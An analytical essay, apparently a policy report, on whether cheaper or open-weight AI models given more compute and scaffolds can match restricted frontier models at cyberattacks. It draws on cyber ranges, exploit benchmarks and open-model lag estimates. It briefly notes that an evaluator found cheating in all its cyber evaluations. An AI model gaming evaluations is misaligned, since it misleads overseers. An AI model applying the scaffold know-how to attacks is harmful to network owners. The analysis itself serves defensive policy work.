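For cyberattacks, the most direct comparisons come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing whether an AI agent can carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network because the agent starts with access to the network, the designers planted a route to full control, and there are no defenders or defensive tools. The agent also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm elsewhere.

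*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no special technical skill from the operator.

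Extra compute could not realistically close a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. Suppose GPT-4o completed one more step, or 59 per cent of its starting score, with every tenfold increase in tokens. It would need eight such increases to catch up, or a quadrillion tokens, which would cost about $850 million at Opus 4.6's prices. Even that estimate is probably too low. The AISI study observed no plateau in the models' performance overall, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judges that GPT-4o had stopped improving well before 10 million tokens. If so, no number of tokens would let it match Opus 4.6.

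The gap between neighbouring generations is much easier to close. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. If another tenfold increase gave Opus 4.6 another six steps, it would match Mythos Preview's average with a billion tokens, for around $850 per run, which many criminals could afford.

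A straight-line estimate is probably optimistic, because the later steps take more work. In the seven-model study, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers then estimated the whole attack would take. AISI also found that no model could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It would have been as useful as any other model to an attacker who needed only the first seven steps, but buying more tokens would not have helped one who wanted the whole network. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation on course. Better software around the model might help an attacker with planning but is less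 likely to supply a missing skill.

Weaker models appear better able to match stronger ones with more compute when tasks are shorter. AISI found that increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best models' limit on cyber tasks from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The same increase raised another recent model's limit from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, so the gap between them grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours.

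The gap hardly changed as a ratio, though, going from 3 times to 3.5 times. If the limits grow as a power of the token budget, the weaker model would need about 6 times as many tokens to reach 2 hours and about 8 times as many to reach 14 hours. These multiples are rough, and the second relies on extending the weaker model's curve beyond the tested budget. They fit the pattern in the invented example, where a shallower slope makes the multiple grow with the target, but here the multiple grows slowly and the extra compute remains modest.

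A model that is weaker on average can still be better at some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. An attacker attempting one of those tasks would not need a larger compute budget to match the newer model with the older one.

### Two tests of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. The results on one test suggest that a weaker model can substitute for a stronger one if given more compute, while the results on another suggest that it can't.

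The first test was a cyber range called The Last Ones. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 runs with 100 million tokens each, and reached step 17 on average. The two most reliable models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

If Kimi K3 has a 10 per cent chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, it would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. With a 70 per cent chance per run, the best model would need three. Kimi K3 would therefore use about ten times as many tokens, or up to 2.9 billion compared with 300 million. If Kimi K3 cost as much to run as GLM-5.2, the 29 runs would cost about $1,300.

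One success in ten runs is weak evidence for exactly how many times more compute the weaker model needs. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.25 and 45 per cent, so an attacker might need as few as 6 runs or as many as 1,200. The runs also wouldn't be independent on a real network, because defenders who noticed a failed attempt could block the attacker's way in.

The second test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and must turn it into an exploit. It earns partial credit for stages such as crashing the program, and the final stage is arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but it reached the final stage on none of the 41 tasks, while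 the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 had no successes, so its result can't be used to calculate how much compute it would need to match the stronger model. If it had the same chance on every task, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 7 per cent. At that upper rate, around 40 attempts at a flaw might be enough. If it lacks a skill that all these exploits require, no number of attempts will produce a working exploit. Only tests with more attempts or larger budgets could distinguish between these possibilities.

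The tests probably give different results because a persistent agent in The Last Ones can find a route that the designers left open, while an agent in ExploitBench has to defeat the standard protections of a modern browser engine. More attempts with Kimi K3 may therefore adequately replace a stronger model for attacking a neglected network, but not for attacking current, well-maintained software.

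ExploitBench covers only part of a browser attack. The model does not have to find the flaw, and its exploit only has to work inside the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

The comparison also measures the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

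The leading models have since improved so much that the original ExploitBench can no longer measure their lead. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it. The same model scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A weaker model that also reaches 100 per cent on the original could still be far behind on new flaws, which are more useful to an attacker.

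### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026, and how they compared mattered because GPT-5.5 was available to the public. AISI at first judged the two to be at a similar level, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. At those rates, a user would need four runs of Mythos Preview or nine of GPT-5.5 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so a little over twice the compute would make up the difference. With only ten runs of each model, the difference itself is uncertain.

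On AISI's other range at the time, extra runs might not have been enough. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, again with no defenders and with the attacker already inside the network. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, while every other model had failed in all of its attempts. The earlier version had also failed, but it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so its ability to attack the industrial equipment wasn't tested.

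Mythos Preview also had a clearer lead in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models (plausible range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5), so the ranges overlap. ExploitBench was one of the benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos Preview's jump on the index. A lead in months can't be converted into a multiple of tokens, because the index doesn't include how each model's results change with its token budget.

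Several early comparisons made the two models look closer than they were. Some testers had used the earlier version of Mythos Preview. On some benchmarks, both models scored near the maximum, so sceptics who cited those results accurately reported a tie, but the tests could not have shown a large lead.

Greater spending may explain much of the apparent leap in models' ability to find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing had just funded a great deal of extra searching by providing free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview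 found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

A weaker model might therefore find similar flaws at little or no extra cost. But it would need more human time because, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

### AISI's hardest range

By late 2026, The Last Ones had become too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, built with the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find ones its designers had not intended.

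*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6 Astra thus matched its successor at about 2.6 times the cost and in 2.8 times the time. If only GPT-6.2 Astra had been restricted, an attacker with unrestricted use of GPT-6 Astra would have spent about $260 and a day more. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, so no multiple can be calculated for it.

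Tests of separate skills would not have predicted such a sharp break. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. Their respective scores were 85 and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51 and 52 per cent on evading detection.

Long attacks magnify these small differences. If an agent has to complete 32 steps in a row and succeeds at each one 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 72 per cent of its attacks. If it succeeds at each step 94 per cent of the time, it finishes only 14 per cent. A larger budget lets the agent retry failed steps, but retrying doesn't help with a step it cannot do at all.

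Zero Energy is more realistic than the earlier ranges but still easier to attack than a defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so scores on such tests may not always reflect the skill they are meant to measure.

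The lack of defenders probably makes substitution look easier than it would be in practice. A weaker model makes up for its failures by making more attempts and running more commands, and each one is another chance to be detected on a monitored network.

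## What scaffolds add to cheaper models

An attacker who can't use the best model may be able to compensate by giving a weaker model a scaffold, as well as by using more tokens. How well the scaffold works depends on which parts of the job the weaker model does badly, because software can take over some parts almost completely and others hardly at all.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort divides the work on software vulnerabilities into five stages. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, the security company whose early test Schneier and Lie cited. The table lists his stages and roughly what a scaffold can do at each.

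| Stage | What it involves | What a scaffold can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Deciding which parts of a large program to examine | Nearly all of it, by sending every file to the model in turn |
| Spotting the flaw | Recognising a mistake in a given piece of code | Little, beyond supplying background and asking again |
| Checking | Separating real flaws from false alarms | A lot if a tool can confirm the flaw, less if the model has to judge |
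| Building an exploit | Turning the flaw into a working attack | Testing and retrying, but not the ideas |
| Patching | Correcting the flaw without breaking the program | Running the program's own tests on each proposed fix |

A cheap model that finds flaws well is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because defenders can often patch a flaw without an exploit, while attackers still have to build one. Kimi K3 failed at the exploit-building stage on ExploitBench.

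### AISLE's test of eight cheap models

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, Fort had tested whether small models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. He gave the models the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained each flaw, so they did not have to search the wider code for it. He also explained where the function's inputs came from and, in some tests, hinted at what to look for. Each model answered a single request and had no tools.

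One of the flaws was a 17-year-old mistake in FreeBSD, an operating system, that gives an outsider full control of any machine running its file-sharing service. All eight models found it, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the harder, 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

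Fort describes AI's ability in this field as jagged, meaning that no model is best at every task. He also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe. The small GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified it as safe, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b and most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models did not. This is weaker evidence for small models than it seems, because AISLE first ran the test in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it. An attacker could still benefit from the unevenness by running several cheap models on the same code, but would also get all their false alarms.

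False alarms were the cheap models' main weakness. A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed. Fort then gave both versions of the function to seven models, usually three times each. They found the flaw in the old version every time, but also reported one in the fixed version in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes. Fort concedes that his prompt probably encouraged the models to find something.

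The perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw is less impressive because a model that flags all code as vulnerable never misses a flaw. Suppose 35 of a program's 35,000 files contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 35 but also flags 10 per cent of the safe files would produce about 3,500 false alarms, so only about one report in a hundred would be real.

Fort also told seven of the models which protections were missing and asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans were plausible, but none included Mythos Preview's solution to the main practical obstacle, and nobody tested the alternatives they suggested. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview is probably better at this than the other models, although he expects tools would narrow the gap.

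He nevertheless concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where the system is the scaffold and the security experts behind it. He argues that a model's intelligence per token is only one of several inputs, and that a team can compensate for a weaker model with cheaper tokens, faster processing and more expertise. A team can afford to run a cheap model on every file, but has to choose where to use an expensive one.

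Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search, and he doesn't dispute that Mythos Preview is highly capable. He argues that any good scaffold would isolate the relevant code anyway. But the test did not cover that step, which is the one AISLE sells. The company earns its money from a system that runs on many models, so it benefits if customers believe that the model matters little. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, completed its purchase of AISLE in November, as Nichols reported in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

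Others soon drew stronger conclusions than Fort had. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented the test as weakening the claim that the model's abilities were exclusive. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that AISLE had in effect asked models to describe a lockpick rather than make one and try it.

### The same flaws without the hints

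Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, repeated the exercise ten days after Anthropic's announcement, but didn't tell the models where in the file to look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model received the whole file containing the flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. It had eight attempts at each of the two flaws.

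None of the 80 attempts fully described either flaw. Qwen came closest on OpenBSD, with one attempt that put the right function first and explained most of the problem. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 put the right function first twice. Opus 4.6 reached it in seven of eight attempts, but only after reporting something else that was wrong.

Semgrep then gave the models only the function, as AISLE had, but without AISLE's hints. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini now found the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, and Qwen in seven of eight. Isolating the code was therefore enough for the simpler FreeBSD flaw but not for the OpenBSD flaw, which Opus and Qwen each explained fully in only one of eight attempts and Gemini missed every time. The hints seem to have helped the weaker models. DeepSeek R1 had found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of AISLE's repeat runs but failed in at least half of Semgrep's.

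Semgrep's test confirms that AISLE left out a hard part of the job. It doesn't measure Mythos Preview's lead, though, because Semgrep didn't give Mythos Preview the same request. Anthropic's scaffold also let Mythos Preview run experiments on the software, a considerable advantage over answering a plain request. The expensive models failed on whole files too, so the result is evidence against the method at least as much as against cheap models.

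Semgrep drew a conclusion close to Fort's. The models did better when a conventional program first picked out suspicious places in the code and the model examined only those. Semgrep sells such programs and admits that the finding was welcome.

### Scanning a whole operating system for under $100

AISLE answered the objection about isolated code by scanning entire operating systems. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scaffold called nano-analyzer, which by default runs on GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. For each file, the model writes a briefing on what the code does and which of its inputs an outsider could control, then uses the briefing to look for flaws. It reviews its own findings sceptically over several more rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code for evidence but never runs the software.

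Fort first tried the scaffold on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, using versions from before and after the fix. His earlier test had also included three of the open-weight models, so comparing their results across the two tests gives a rough idea of what the scaffold changed.

| Model | Found the flaw: plain request | Found the flaw: scaffold | Cleared the fixed code: plain request | Cleared the fixed code: scaffold |
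|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scaffold, the three models together cleared the fixed code in eight of nine runs, up from five, but they found the real flaw in only six of nine, down from nine. Part of the decline probably comes from the harder task, since the models now had to read a 1,653-line file instead of a single function. Sceptical review can also throw out real flaws along with false ones. An attacker who can run the scan several times will mind missed flaws less than a long list of false alarms.

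AISLE then scanned FreeBSD's whole kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the automatic review. Fort's team used coding assistants to help examine closely the 30 to 40 findings with the scaffold's highest confidence ratings, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as the flaw Anthropic found. Another was a 26-year-old memory error whose seriousness the FreeBSD security team was still assessing. API charges for the weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, came to under $100.

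This is good evidence that a scaffold can take over the searching stage, but weaker evidence that a cheap model can do the whole job. People and other AI tools did the final checking, the $100 leaves out the people's time, and nobody built an exploit from the results. Fort also says that nano-analyzer would miss many complicated flaws. AISLE's full system had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and nano-analyzer could reliably find only a handful of them.

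In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar then ran the published scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Neither model's final list included the known flaw the first time. When clearbluejar repeated the steps that had failed, Gemma 4 31B reported the flaw in all 17 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it through the review in 11 of 14. The first failures were partly bad luck, and an attacker who reran the scan would probably have found the flaw.

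Repeating the runs did not eliminate the false alarms. The author read all 30 findings that Gemma's first run had marked as real and judged 29 of them wrong. The author then added a stage to the scaffold that required the same model to work out whether an outsider could reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5, and the other model's from 21 to 4. Gemma's original list had not included the known flaw, so the author submitted it to the new stage separately, and the stage kept it all five times.

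Because the model stayed the same, the scaffold alone shortened the lists. The new stage made the results easier to use, but it did not help the model spot anything new. The experiments, including the failed ones, cost about $12 in total. The author teaches a course on building such scaffolds and so, like AISLE, has a commercial reason to stress their importance.

### Two rounds on curl

AISLE's best evidence that its system can compete with Mythos Preview comes from curl, a heavily audited program in which Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, never used the model. According to his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), someone with access scanned curl and sent him the report in May. Of the four findings his team rejected, three concerned documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug.

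Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools, and he called the excitement about it mainly marketing. Those earlier tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that these fixes had left fewer and harder bugs for Mythos Preview to find, and that the model might do better on other software.

His post prompted many others to search curl for vulnerabilities. The next version, released in June, fixed 18, which Stenberg called a record for the project in his release post on daniel.haxx.se. SecurityWeek reports that 14 were low severity and four were medium. AISLE found six of the 18. Researchers using Anthropic's models found one, as did researchers using OpenAI's, according to the company's own count in *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl* (2026).

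The second round was closer to a direct comparison. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its system and sent curl 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. These six were among the ten that daniel.haxx.se (2026) lists for the September release.

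These are real flaws in current software, and curl's own team decided which ones counted. They are strong evidence that one scan by a leading model misses many flaws and that a better system can find some of them. They don't establish that a cheap model in a good scaffold matches Mythos. AISLE doesn't say which models it used on curl or how much it spent, and Fort has said that its system has used Anthropic's models among others. AISLE had also studied curl since autumn 2025 and counts the project among its customers. It is also unclear how much effort went into the Mythos scans.

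AISLE makes similar comparisons for other software in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where Fort counts three publicly credited FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic. In the April release of OpenSSL, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, which AISLE had also reported. These counts depend on how hard each company looked, and Fort notes that either may have found flaws that are not yet public. He claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, but says this claim does not extend to writing exploits. Even if he is right, an attacker who relied on a system like AISLE's would still need another way to write them.

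### Keeping the scaffold and changing the model

If the system mattered much more than the model, a better model in the same scaffold would make little difference. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems), has tested this by running different models inside its own agents. Its benchmark consists of web applications with known vulnerabilities, and an agent has to exploit the vulnerability, not just describe it.

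Ziegler (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18 per cent and GPT-5.5 missed 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 did better without the applications' source code than GPT-5 did with it, even though having the source code is a large advantage.

XBOW's later post, *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), reports that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. If both posts used the same set of tasks, Opus 4.6's earlier miss rate of 18 per cent implies a rate of about 10 per cent for Mythos Preview, the same as GPT-5.5's. Mythos Preview was the most accurate model for a given number of tokens, but not for a given amount of money, because Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for Opus. Ziegler concludes that it is often better to let GPT-5.5 work for longer.

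This supports the futility argument, but only for a close rival that was already on public sale. GPT-5's miss rate suggests that a much weaker model would not have done as well in XBOW's agents. XBOW also has a stake in the comparison, since *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced in June that XBOW's product would use GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has reported a much larger gap on exploits, according to Bot Mutiny. With the same scaffold, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the scaffold, a pipeline with separate stages for finding flaws, validating them, assessing whether they are exploitable and writing patches. GPT-6 Cyber's run cost $1.2 million in API charges, or about $1,270 per vulnerability exploited.

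Even with professional software around it, the older model, Sol, produced fewer than a fifth as many exploits as GPT-6 Cyber. More runs would help Sol only with flaws it can sometimes exploit, and nobody has published how many of the remaining 782 are of that kind. GPT-6 Cyber is newer and also has special security training, which Sol lacks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The gap was smaller between two security-trained models on a different test, ExploitGym, where the model receives a known vulnerability to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 per cent. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

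A fixed scaffold can bias a comparison between models if its designers tuned it for one of them. For example, XBOW asked models whether particular commands were safe to run on a client's site, using prompts it had optimised for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku was right 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 77.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.

Irregular avoids some of this problem on FrontierCyber, its test on real and current software. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that Irregular reports the success rate of whichever scaffold worked best. Irregular later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 15 per cent of the medium challenges and 17 per cent of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra on 30 and 39 per cent. If Irregular chose the best scaffold for both models, a badly matched scaffold does not explain Sol's lower scores,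 though a better scaffold than any that Irregular tried could still raise them.

### Whether the stronger model gains more

A scaffold that improves a weaker model is usually available to users of the stronger one too, and it can widen the gap between them. If a scaffold multiplied each model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four, a weaker model's success rate would rise from 5 to 17 per cent and a stronger model's from 30 to 63 per cent, so the gap would grow from 25 points to 46. On easy tasks, where the stronger model might already succeed 90 per cent of the time, its rate would rise only to 97 per cent, so the weaker model can catch up.

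In XBOW's tests, letting the agents read an application's source code increased Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 from 42 per cent fewer misses to 55 per cent fewer, because Mythos Preview is especially good at reading code. Access to the live website narrowed the gap between Mythos Preview and the weaker models. All the models did worse without it, but the weaker models' results got worse by more.

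A wider gap between the restricted model and the cheaper one does not stop an attack that the cheaper model can now carry out. The gap matters more when defenders have the restricted model, because they may find and fix a flaw before the attacker's cheaper system finds it.

### How scaffolds spread

Once somebody publishes a scaffold, anyone can copy and improve it without permission from the company whose model is restricted, and nobody can recall the copies. AISLE released nano-analyzer, a single program of about 1,700 lines, for anyone to use. Clearbluejar ran it on different models, added the stage that removes false alarms, and published the result under an open licence, so the next user can start from the improved version.

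The best scaffolds may not spread this way, because they are commercial products. AISLE gave away the simple scanner but sells the system that found the flaws the scanner missed. Someone who copies the program also doesn't gain the knowledge behind it. Fort's team wrote security expertise into the prompts, which mainly cover memory errors in C and C++ programs, so anyone looking for other kinds of flaw would have to write new prompts. The team also had to do a surprising amount of engineering to read GPT-5.4 nano's answers, because the model could spot a decades-old flaw but could not reliably format its findings as instructed.

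Even experienced users have to step in. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a practitioner's multi-model workflow and its first practical test, on the OpenBSD flaw. The practitioner had to steer Opus 4.6 by hand to confirm that the flaw was real, although Anthropic had already published an account of it.

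## How long a restricted model stays ahead, and what defenders do with the time

Tokens and scaffolds determine what an attacker can do with today's models. But developers keep releasing new models, and eventually one that anyone can download will match the restricted one. Until then, defenders with access to the restricted model have better tools than most attackers. How much this helps depends on how long that lead lasts and how quickly defenders patch their software.

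### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate that the best recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then matched each open model with a closed model that had a similar average success rate, and counted the time between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it lagged by four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months. AISI found the same matches in a larger test with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, so the small token budget doesn't explain the result.

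The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI has only a few simulated networks and treats these results as weaker evidence. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, suspects that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones.

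GLM-5.2 also cost about half as much as Opus 4.6 for a run on the range. On the narrow tasks that both models always solved, it cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. An attacker who waited four months for an equivalent of Opus 4.6 would therefore have saved about half the price or more. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

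AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. More importantly, the estimate compares open models with closed ones from February or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both brought unusually large advances in April, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how long open models will take to match them.

By October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with a score of 160 (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It ranked between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mythos Preview, also from April, had scored 165.

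Epoch AI's estimate of the lag looks longer than AISI's, but the two organisations seem to have counted differently. March and April were six to seven months before Epoch AI made its comparison, but only four to five months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. If Epoch AI had counted from release to release, as AISI does, its figure would fall within AISI's range. AISI's method estimates how soon an open equivalent appears, whereas Epoch AI's measures the age of the best freely available capability on a given day, which increases until somebody releases a better open model.

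A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 8 points between the March and April models, so a GLM-5.3 score three points higher or lower would have changed its lag by only about a month. Six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 still hadn't matched it. GLM-5.3 scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

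*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 had caught up with the restricted model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. On CyberGym, where a model has to find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. If these tests are representative, the restricted model's lead in finding flaws lasted less than five months, while its lead in building exploits against hardened software lasted longer.

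Open models trail by less on general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind on 3 December. However, public benchmarks may underestimate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private ones. AISI's tasks are private, so its estimate should be less affected.

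### Why other developers catch up

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Heim and Pilz summarise their analysis of this process, written with Nicholas Brown, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

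Better hardware and better algorithms both contributed. The computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every 24 months between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, new algorithms halved the computation needed for this task every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost each year by a factor of

2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

Over four years, that comes to a factor of about 160, close to the 200-fold fall from $1,000 to $5.

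Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect lets developers with small budgets train models that only the richest could afford before. The performance effect gives the richest developers a better model for the same money. Therefore, by the time a small company can train a model with one dangerous capability, a leading company already has a model with a more dangerous one.

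Restricting the leader's model can't stop this spread, because other developers train their own. But it leaves time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its arrival elsewhere, which Heim and Pilz call a critical period. Governments can use this time to prepare, and leading developers can use their better models to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This defence may not work in biotechnology, where even a much better model might not protect people from an attack.

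The analysis assumes that all developers benefit equally from new hardware and algorithms and that their budgets stay constant. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret, which helps them stay ahead. But their lead matters less once older models are good enough for an attack. If last year's best model can already break into a neglected hospital network easily, an attacker has no reason to want a newer one.

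Running models is getting cheaper too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If an attack costs M times what the attacker can pay today, it becomes affordable after

ln M / ln 13 years

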